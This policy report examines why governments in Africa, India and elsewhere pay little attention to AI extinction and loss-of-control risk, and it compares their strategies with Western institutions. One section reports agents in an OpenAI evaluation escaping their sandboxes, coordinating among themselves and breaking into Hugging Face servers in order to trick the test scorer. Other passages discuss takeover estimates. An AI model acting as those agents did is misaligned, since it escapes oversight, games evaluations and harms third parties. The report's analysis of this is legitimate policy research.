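# Why extinction and loss-of-control risks from AI receive little policy attention in developing countries

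## The risks and the countries in question

Governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America have in recent years published strategies for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these strategies treat AI as a means of development, and the dangers they discuss are mostly deepfakes, biased decisions, leaks of personal data, cybercrime and lost jobs. They give much less space to the risk that AI systems might escape human control or help cause a disaster as large as human extinction. The United States, Britain, the European Union and a few Asian countries have set up institutes partly to address such dangers. Researchers and officials offer several explanations for the difference. One is that poor countries have more pressing needs. Another is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening, and a third is that a country that builds no advanced AI has no say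 over it anyway. Even if these explanations are correct, they do not necessarily show that the neglect is wise.

### The kinds of risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for the risk of an outcome that would, in the wording quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, even if everyone survived it. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. People who work on these risks care about small probabilities because the loss would be so large. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories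 of value even a slight reduction in the risk would be enormously valuable.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or ruin that humanity as a whole would survive, such as an engineered virus that killed fifty million people and then stopped spreading. Bostrom counts a risk as existential only if it is both global and terminal. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, notes that this definition excludes genocide. People in a country that has lived through a genocide may find it odd to rank it below existential risks.

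Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Official definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions and proposed three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to end. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as their example.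 A headline about an AI that "escaped control" could refer to any of the three.

Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as deepfakes, fraud, bias, privacy violations and job losses. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-altered audio clips and automated social media accounts spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. "Extreme risk" here means existential risk, catastrophic loss of control, and the misuse of AI to cause mass casualties.

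### The Hugging Face break-in

An event from July 2026 comes up in nearly every later debate about loss of control. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

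The agents found a way onto the internet and left messages for one another on a shared file server. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and ran code on dozens of its servers. No human had directed them to do so, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that he and two other outside investigators found from the records that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the reason the agents gave most often was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

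The direct damage was small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets and no other customer content. According to the same article, California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested that allegation.

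OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has followed the field for four decades, blamed "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). These two readings are compatible. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, the event looks like a deviation, since people stopped it and little lasting harm followed. But they were slow to catch it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's staff traced it to their own agents only on 20 July.

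### Why "long-term" is a disputed label

Writers on AI policy often divide AI risks into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, warned that these labels conflate four separate things: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A risk can rank high on one of these and low on another. When people forget this, they misread each other's arguments. For instance, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, though Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the two actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

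Three cases show how badly the labels fit.

A pathogen designed with the help of AI could kill millions, so it counts as an extreme risk and tends to be classed as "long-term", but people have already tried to use AI for this kind of work. In the *Financial Express*, Inder Gopal, a research professor at the Indian Institute of Science, described a threat report that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026. It lists five thwarted attempts to use AI to speed up work on harmful biological agents. In one, someone was trying to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and turned to a competitor's model when Anthropic's filter blocked the requests. It remains uncertain how much AI adds to the danger, and the probability of a catastrophe is unknown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still hard to judge how far practical barriers,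 such as getting hold of materials, hold such people back.

Election deepfakes, by contrast, already exist, and nobody doubts that people make them, but their severity varies. Most do little, while Segun and colleagues report that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech made ethnic conflict worse during the Tigray War in Ethiopia. Some details are also uncertain. Segun and colleagues describe the Kenyan clips of 2022 as AI-altered audio, while Iluobe and Selvan (2026), who cite them in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, write only of "altered" audio. It is easier to establish that somebody doctored a recording than to establish how the recording affected an election.

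The third case is the concentration of power in a few AI firms. It is already happening gradually and its effects could last for generations, so classifying it only as near-term or long-term would not help a ministry. The harm could range from high prices and weak bargaining positions to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which would meet the second half of Bostrom's definition. Iluobe and Selvan divide AI safety into "proximate" and "structural" concerns and class concentration of power as structural, along with misaligned AI, although they also hold that dependence on foreign technology is already building up.

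### How soon, according to whom

Another problem with the label in 2026 is that several prominent people in the industry no longer think the danger is far off. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in six to twelve months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), a column that rejects the alarm.

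In November Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation and until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US army. He added that no model yields a number for this risk and that any figure is somebody's opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

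These estimates cannot be averaged because they concern different events: extinction, a takeover, and control of the internet. All three men also have ties to companies that build AI, which let them see unreleased systems that outsiders cannot. Those ties may also give them a motive to issue warnings, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful can help advertise it.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, an American research institute, does not accept such numbers as forecasts. He calls them "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. In 2025 he and his colleagues examined three ways AI might wipe out humanity: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that extinction could not be ruled out but that anyone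 attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030 but insists that AI is already doing real harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control, but its evidence stopped in December 2025, seven months before the break-in.

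Vermeer's objection is about certainty, so at most it gives a government reason to treat the danger as unproven, not as long-term. A government can postpone a distant problem, but someone should keep watch on one that is unproven and possibly imminent.

### Who builds frontier AI, and who does not

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and Gopal describes these as catching up with the frontier. Nearly every other country is a customer. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah says this of Africa and the wider Global South in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, and adds that the customers may bear a disproportionate share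 of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the share of people who use AI is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries.

Three labels for the countries discussed here are used interchangeably but have different meanings. A developing country is a low- or middle-income country, or one that claims the status in international bodies. "Global South" is a political term associated with a history of colonial rule and of bargaining together against richer states. It has no official list, so membership of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, is often used as a stand-in. "Outside the West" covers every country outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, regardless of income.

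China loosely fits all three labels. It calls itself a developing country and negotiates alongside the Group of 77, and the World Bank's 2025 classification still listed it as an upper-middle-income economy, just below the high-income threshold. But it builds frontier AI, so arguments about countries that lack the technology don't apply to it. The United Arab Emirates is rich and trains its own large models, yet it belongs to the Group of 77. Singapore, which is richer still, is also a member. South Korea was once poor and is now a high-income economy, and in 2021 the UN's trade and development body moved it into its group of developed countries. It is outside the West and is a close American ally.

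Singapore and South Korea both have AI safety institutes, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July 2026, lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. This is good evidence that interest in extreme risk is not limited to the West. It is weak evidence of what a low-income country can or will do, and Kenya or Bangladesh would be a better place to look for that.

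### Two kinds of strategy

The type of document also matters. A national AI strategy sets out a government's aims, investments and rules for AI. A technology or economic ministry usually writes it, often with help from universities, companies and foreign donors. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, came from the ministry for information, communications and the digital economy. A national security strategy ranks the threats to the state and sets out how the state will meet them. The president's or prime minister's office normally leads the work through a national security council or adviser, with contributions from the armed forces, intelligence services and foreign ministry. Many governments keep their security strategy secret or have never written one.

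The division shows even in work on extreme risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes forewords from Britain's minister for AI and online safety and from Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology. Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, an emphasis one would expect from a minister whose job is to spread the technology. For AI to enter the other kind of document, officials would first have to accept it as a threat that calls for security measures, a process that scholars of international relations call securitisation. A technology ministry may leave loss of control out of its strategy simply because it regards the subject as somebody else's job, if it has considered it.

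## How policy attention is measured, and how much extreme risk receives

A technology ministry's strategy alone is a poor measure of what a government does about loss of control, because the ministry may regard that risk as another office's job. Adding a sentence to a strategy also takes little effort, while an office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities needs staff, computers and a budget. The comparison below therefore uses five levels of policy attention, which were devised for this report and are not used by any official index.

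- Naming: an official text mentions an extreme risk from AI.
- Category: the risk has a heading of its own, for instance in a risk register, so that officials do not simply file it under cybersecurity or ethics.
- Body: some office has the job of following the risk.
- Rule or test: developers have to check for the danger, or the state checks for them.
- Money or rehearsal: the government pays for work on the risk or practises its response.

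A government can skip a level. For example, it might send an envoy to meetings about a risk that none of its own documents mention. A planned measure is counted as a plan, not as a measure already taken. The levels cover only extreme risk, so a strict law against deepfakes does not count, however much good it does. They measure how much a government does about extreme risk, not how much it should do.

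Applying the levels by searching for phrases will lead to errors. For example, Segun and colleagues use the words "loss of control" in a heading, but the text beneath it is about militants who might hijack AI-enabled weapons, mercenaries who use AI without oversight, and terrorists who use it to make propaganda. In all these cases the danger comes from people with bad intentions, which is a serious problem in the Sahel but a different one from an AI system that nobody can stop.

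### A survey of African speeches and strategies

The most detailed evidence on developing countries comes from Africa. In July 2026, Iluobe and Selvan published a study of how African governments talk about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten states and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. They read and coded every document by hand because the collection was too small and too mixed to sort by topic with software.

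They scored each strategy on tone, development emphasis, safety and framework depth. Tone could be enthusiastic (AI as an opportunity), instrumental (AI as a development tool that needs managing) or cautious (AI as something that calls for restraint). Development emphasis was the weight a document gave to economic growth and better public services. The safety score measured how prominent ethics, governance and risk management were, and framework depth measured institutional detail, such as monitoring and enforcement. They also sorted the speakers into "Development Champions", who talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates", who stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers", who do a good deal of both.

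The table combines their two sets of results. It leaves out development emphasis, which was high everywhere except in Morocco's speeches (medium), and framework depth, which was "substantive" everywhere except in Mauritania (moderate).

| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
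| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
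| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – | – |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – | – |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – |
| Uganda | – | – | Low | Development Champion |

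Development is the main theme nearly everywhere. Nigeria ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Safety scores vary much more, and six of the thirteen national strategies score low. When governments discuss safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these risks "proximate" and found little sustained discussion of "structural" risks, such as the erosion of democracy or the dangers of increasingly capable frontier systems.

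Nine countries appear in both halves of the table, which allows a comparison that Iluobe and Selvan do not dwell on. In four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia), politicians give safety less weight in speeches than officials gave it in the strategy, and only South Africa's politicians give it more. The drop is steepest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, told the public broadcaster in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". A strategy therefore probably overstates how much a government's leaders think about risk of any kind. Iluobe and Selvan also warn that strategies tend to promise more than governments can soon deliver.

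### What the scores can and cannot show

The safety score covers ethics, governance and risk management in general, so a strategy devoted entirely to privacy and bias could earn a "High" without addressing extreme risk. Nigeria's document scores high and includes a formal framework for assessing risk. The method section describes a distinction between proximate safety, structural safety and minimal engagement with either, but the published tables use a single scale from low to high. They therefore do not show which governments, if any, discussed AI that escapes control.

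The "structural" group is also too broad here, since it combines misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare) with concentration of power. Iluobe and Selvan match the group to the socioeconomic and environmental harm domain of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. In the repository, AI that pursues its own goals falls under a different domain, on the safety and failures of AI systems. Even the line between proximate and structural is blurred. Kenya's strategy treats the power of online platforms as a governance problem, which closely resembles concentration of power, yet Iluobe and Selvan cite it as an example when describing how proximate concerns dominate.

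The study found very little government concern about structural risks, a group that includes misaligned AI, so it implies that governments paid little attention to misaligned AI too. The broad grouping would have been a serious flaw if the study had found a lot of concern, because readers couldn't have told how much of it was about extreme risk. Engineered pathogens and other mass-casualty misuse fit neither of the study's two groups well, so the study is weak evidence about how much attention they receive.

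Some smaller problems affect how far to trust individual rows. The introduction mentions strategies from twelve countries, while the data section and the table have thirteen, which is probably a harmless slip. A more important problem is that the prose and the tables disagree in places. The prose groups Ethiopia with the countries that care mostly about adoption, although its strategy scores medium-high on safety. It also places South Africa among the leaders on governance, although its strategy scores below Ethiopia's. These descriptions seem to be based on the speeches rather than the strategies. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether two people coded each document separately and reached the same result. They also left out some material because of language and translation problems, and included only speeches with AI as a central focus, so a defence minister's speech about national security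 that mentioned AI would be excluded.

The overall pattern holds despite these limitations. But the study includes no scores for Western countries such as Spain or Canada, so its table cannot show that African governments neglect extreme risk more than others do. The study acknowledges that Africa is not alone in putting adoption before governance.

### What 26.8% is a percentage of

In August 2025 Segun and colleagues reported that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries and 19 topics, including "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". It includes 41 African countries, with evidence of activity on this topic in 11.

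The share is therefore based on 41 countries, while the African Union has 55 member states. If none of the other 14 had any qualifying evidence, the share would fall to 20%. The test for counting a country was also generous, because it required evidence under only one of three headings: government frameworks, government actions, or the work of non-state actors. A country could count because of a university's or charity's work even if its government had done nothing. Only Kenya had evidence under all three headings.

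The topic is also much wider than extreme risk. Accuracy and reliability include whether a diagnostic tool works in a clinic with poor data and frequent power cuts. The activities that Segun and colleagues describe are mostly general commitments. Rwanda's AI policy, for example, calls for ethical and safety precautions so that AI benefits citizens without harming them. The share of African countries with any activity on loss of control or extinction must have been far below 26.8%, though the index does not measure it.

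The data are also old. They were collected from November 2021 to November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The figure therefore excludes nearly everything governments have done since, including South Africa's 2024 framework and the strategies of Kenya and Nigeria. One advantage of the index over the study by Iluobe and Selvan is that it also covers the rest of the world. Africa had the lowest average score of any region on this topic.

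### The African Union's sentence on existential risk

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) gives the African Union Commission, the organisation's executive arm, the task of leading Africa's part in global debates about AI governance and the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The task appears near the end, among the recommendations on global governance. Iluobe and Selvan, who had this strategy in their collection, conclude that structural risks seemingly receive "no attention at all" in existing policy. That is slightly too strong, since the African Union has named existential risk and assigned a body to discuss it.

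The actions listed under the recommendation do not mention existential risk again. They include a coordination mechanism, training for diplomats, a web portal for AI events and bids to host global meetings. The strategy's main list of risks has no separate group for extreme risk. Its four groups are environmental risks, system-level risks (bias and privacy), structural risks (such as job losses, gender inequality and unequal access to AI) and "risks to African values", which include disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

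Extinction and loss of control would fit most naturally in the African Union document's chapter on safety and security. There, "safe and secure" means that unauthorised people cannot get into AI systems, that data do not leak, and that staff find and fix breaches quickly. The chapter then lists digital threats, threats to political systems, and physical threats as AI becomes part of infrastructure and weapons. Its source for these threats is an annex to the discussion paper that the British government published before the Bletchley summit. The main part of that paper has a section on loss of control. The African Union chapter uses the material on misuse, though its drafters may have seen only the annex.

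Several passages discuss risks related to extreme risk, but not extreme risk itself. One warns that military AI could wrongly predict a conflict and set off an arms race. Another refers to a 2021 resolution, adopted before ChatGPT's release, in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked states to maintain human control over AI and to treat this as a human rights principle. A government could use that principle to support rules on loss of control.

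The strategy also proposes an independent ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build new large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. Of the strategy's proposals, this comes closest to a rule or test. But it would apply to research groups that ask for permission, and the companies that build frontier AI are in California and China. According to the implementation chapter, the money for the strategy still has to be raised from member states and outside partners. Phase one runs through 2025 and 2026, and the core projects start only in 2028, after a review.

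Segun and colleagues report that the African Union has appointed an advisory group on AI and its impact on peace, security and governance. The group could take up loss of control, but its remit is much broader.

### Kenya and Nigeria

The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, published by the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy in March 2025, opens with the hope of making Kenya Africa's leading AI hub. Its introduction warns of automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance, all of which are things people do with AI. The glossary defines edge computing and retrieval-augmented generation (a way of letting a model look things up) but has no entry for safety, alignment or control. Iluobe and Selvan, who coded the whole document, identify data colonialism, lost jobs and platform power as its distinctive concerns.

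The acknowledgements list Britain's foreign ministry, Germany's development ministry, the European Union and a Canadian development agency as supporters. This strategy still contains little about extreme risk, although people sometimes suspect that Western governments export their worries about AI along with their aid. The Western officials who fund development projects may not be the ones who worry about loss of control.

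Kenya's institutions for AI are still mostly plans. An AI task force, universities, companies and civil society are to help carry out the country's AI strategy, but the International Science Council (2026) noted in February that no timeline had been set. The law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, finds that nobody currently oversees AI as such, although the Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made by machines alone.

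Kenya has gone further than any of its neighbours, in ways its strategy does not show. It is the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of governments that compare methods for testing advanced models. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the network's launch in the United States in November 2024. Kenya has no safety institute of its own, but having an envoy who attends such meetings partly meets the third level, which is having a body whose job is to follow the risk.

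Nigeria's final strategy dates from September 2025. According to the OECD, which keeps a database of AI policies, it provides for an ethics expert group, an independent AI regulator and a national risk management framework that covers economic, ethical, societal and technical risks. Loss of control could fall under technical risks, but the framework has no separate category for it. Buza and Taha (2026) found in August that Nigeria still had no AI law of its own, though several bills were pending.

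The sources cited in the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency, help explain what risk means in that document. They include the American standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a KPMG survey on AI risk, an accountancy magazine's article on the subject and a World Economic Forum piece about the biggest AI risks to businesses. An earlier draft, the Nigerian government's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), includes "Chief Risk Officer" in its list of abbreviations. This is the risk management of banks and large companies, in which an organisation keeps its own systems from causing losses. It does not naturally lead to the question of what happens if another country's system escapes control.

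The final document credits 151 contributors from universities, ministries, start-ups and banks, and from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. No contributor is listed under the armed forces, the police or an intelligence service, so Nigeria's security agencies may have views on extreme risk that this strategy does not reflect.

These three cases are not enough to generalize about the developing world. The African Union mentions two texts from other regions. One is a guide on AI governance and ethics that Southeast Asian states adopted in 2024. The other is the Santiago Declaration of 2023, in which 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries drew on UNESCO's ethics principles. Both focus on ethics, as the African documents do. But regional texts are weak evidence of what the government of Chile or Indonesia does, so they do not justify applying the African scores to those countries.

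### Europe, Britain and the United States on the same scale

Most countries' AI strategies, including those of rich countries, are about growth. The African Union counts 67 countries that produced a strategy between 2017 and 2023, and describes these strategies as largely concerned with business, competitiveness, research and skills. Britain's 2021 strategy fits that description, but in one sentence the government also promises to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a very capable system whose goals differ from ours. A comparison based only on whether such risks are mentioned would rate Britain in 2021 and the African Union in 2024 about the same.

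They differ in what happened next. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a task force on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. Its staff test leading companies' models, some of them before release, for dangerous abilities, including evading human control. The companies take part voluntarily. Britain therefore reaches all five levels, although it relies on testing rather than a binding rule.

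The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that explains how to comply lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them.

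The United States is hard to classify. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and its definition of those models included ones that could evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government's AI safety institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new mandate prioritized cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control.

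Trump dismissed warnings of extreme AI risk at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. UN secretary-general António Guterres had called for more oversight, supported by a new UN science report that warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump replied within the hour that the people who now said AI would kill everyone had earlier said the same about global warming, according to Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. He called international control a "globalist scheme" and said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*.

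Trump's UN speech is good evidence about what the United States will support abroad, but weaker evidence about what its agencies do at home, since officials can keep testing for a risk that the president dismisses. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* reports that Washington and Beijing were discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI at the time of the speech. Mint adds that Trump had earlier said the Justice Department would monitor the technology if necessary. The revocation of Biden's order also shows that a government's level of policy attention can fall.

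| | Named | Own category | Body | Rule or test | Money or rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Yes, in a recommendation | No | Partly: the Commission leads in global debates | Ethics board proposed | Still to be raised |
| Kenya | Little sign of it in the strategy | None found | Partly: envoy to the institutes' network | None found | None found |
| Nigeria | Little sign of it in the strategy | None found | General AI bodies planned | General risk framework planned | None found |
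| European Union | Yes | Yes | AI Office | Binding duty on developers | Yes, for staff and supervision |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | AI Security Institute | Tests by agreement | Yes |
| United States | Yes, but the president rejects it | Mainly for misuse | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests by agreement; a California law | Yes |

The gap between the three African rows and the three Western ones is widest in the columns on the right. African governments could close the gap in naming extreme risks by writing a paragraph, but closing the other gaps would take specialists, access to the models and money.

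### The West and the rest, or builders and buyers?

The table does not show a simple contrast between the West and everyone else. Japan, Singapore and South Korea have safety institutes, and Kenya belongs to the same network. The loudest dismissal of extreme risk in 2026 came from the US president. At the same UN session, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, spoke about protecting children from AI, a near-term concern that people usually associate with developing countries. China, Brazil, South Africa, Morocco, the United Arab Emirates and India, with its AI guidelines, also complicate the contrast.

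Perhaps attention to extreme risk depends on whether a country builds frontier AI or only buys it. Countries that build it have the models and the engineers to test them, so they might be expected to give the risk more attention. The American institute fits this idea, and so does Britain's, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Gulf News reports that neither the United States nor China signed when leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures shortly before the UN session, warning that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it. Building frontier AI seems to make it easier for a government to examine the danger but less attractive to accept limits.

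Countries that build no frontier AI are not uniformly worried either. More than 160 of them, out of 193 UN members, are also missing from that list. Signing an appeal reaches only the first of the five levels.

The countries divide more cleanly by wealth than along either of these lines, at least at the costlier levels. Segun and colleagues list ten members of the institutes' network: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is the only member that is not rich and the only one without a safety institute. Most of the others build little or no frontier AI. Most are also close partners of the United States, which hosted the launch, so membership may partly reflect who was invited. Ten members are too few to separate the effect of wealth from that of alliances.

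## When a risk becomes a national security matter: the case of India

India is an exception to the pattern of rich countries having safety institutes and poor countries lacking them. It is poorer than every member of the institutes' network except Kenya, and it was not on the list of ten, yet it has an AI safety institute. In November 2025 its government published guidelines that treat loss of control over AI as a separate category of risk, which the African Union, Kenya and Nigeria have not done. India also has nuclear weapons, a National Security Council and a long history of terrorist attacks. If security officials in any developing country without frontier AI took up loss of control after a technology ministry had named it as a risk, India's would be likely candidates.

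### How an issue becomes a security issue

In the 1995 book chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver argues that calling something a security problem is itself an action, like making a promise or placing a bet. A government that does so claims a special right to use whatever means it needs to block the threat. The threat must be one that could end the state's existence as a sovereign unit, because only such a threat takes priority over every other question. In 1998 Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea into a full theory of securitisation. *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* summarises the process as someone presenting an issue as an existential threat and an audience then accepting that claim. If the audience doesn't accept it, there is only a "securitising move". "Existential" here refers to the survival of whatever is under threat,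 usually a state and not necessarily humanity.

Wæver did not think more security was always better. People in power can use the security label to take control of an issue for their own ends, and the label brings habits of military defence. A government that keeps AI out of its security debate may therefore have good reasons. Wæver also held that security refers to the state, which makes human extinction an awkward fit because it would threaten no state in particular. An official who wants a security council to discuss extinction risk has to explain how it would affect India.

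Ayoob (1991), in *The Security Problematic of the Third World*, gave a reason why such an explanation might not easily persuade people in newer states. Western scholars mostly assumed that threats to a state come from abroad and are military. Ayoob argued that European states could make this assumption because they had spent centuries consolidating themselves at home, while much of the insecurity of Third World states comes from within their borders. He therefore defined security by the weaknesses that could bring down or seriously weaken a state's territory, institutions or regime. A famine or a debt crisis counts only if it becomes bad enough to do that. By this test, a deepfake that sets off a large riot could be a security matter straight away, while an AI system that escapes from a data centre in California becomes one only when officials can see how it would cause disorder at home.

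Ayoob was writing about a large and varied group of countries as the Cold War ended. He did not deny that they had foreign enemies. India has some, so his theory may explain only part of what worries Indian officials.

### Six categories of risk

A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of the engineering university IIT Madras wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The eleven people listed as taking part came from the technology ministry and its AI programme, the telecoms department, the government policy institute NITI Aayog, a university, a law firm and a software industry group. None of them represented the armed forces, the home ministry or an intelligence agency.

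The committee's main aim was to help AI spread through the economy. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal. The principles come from an August 2025 report on AI in finance, written for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. On risk, the committee reviewed the existing literature and settled on six categories:

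- malicious uses, such as deepfakes and the poisoning of training data;
- bias and discrimination;
- transparency failures, such as using personal data without consent;
- systemic risks, including disruption caused by market concentration or geopolitical instability;
- loss of control over AI systems, "which could disrupt public order and safety";
- national security, including disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

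The committee associates loss of control with harm to domestic order, which is close to what Ayoob would have predicted. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, a disruption of public order would be a deviation or, at worst, bounded loss of control. Nothing in the entry suggests that the loss could be permanent. The words "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the document.

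The drafters had probably come across the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Their introduction mentions that some experts expect AI to outperform people in scientific research and creative work within a decade, and a note cites a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The committee did not mention that more than a third of respondents in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

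Listing loss of control separately from national security makes the risk more visible, but may also mean that no agency takes responsibility for it. Counter-terrorism and border security, which the committee puts under national security, already have ministries, budgets and officials with authority, whereas no existing agency is the obvious choice to handle AI that its operators can no longer control.

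Only some official summaries have kept the entry. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), an official digest published in February, includes both loss of control and national security among the risks. In a release two months earlier, the Press Information Bureau (2025) gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as its examples of risks. Press releases have to be short and these were only examples, but they suggest which risks the government thinks of first.

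### Agents, overrides and circuit breakers

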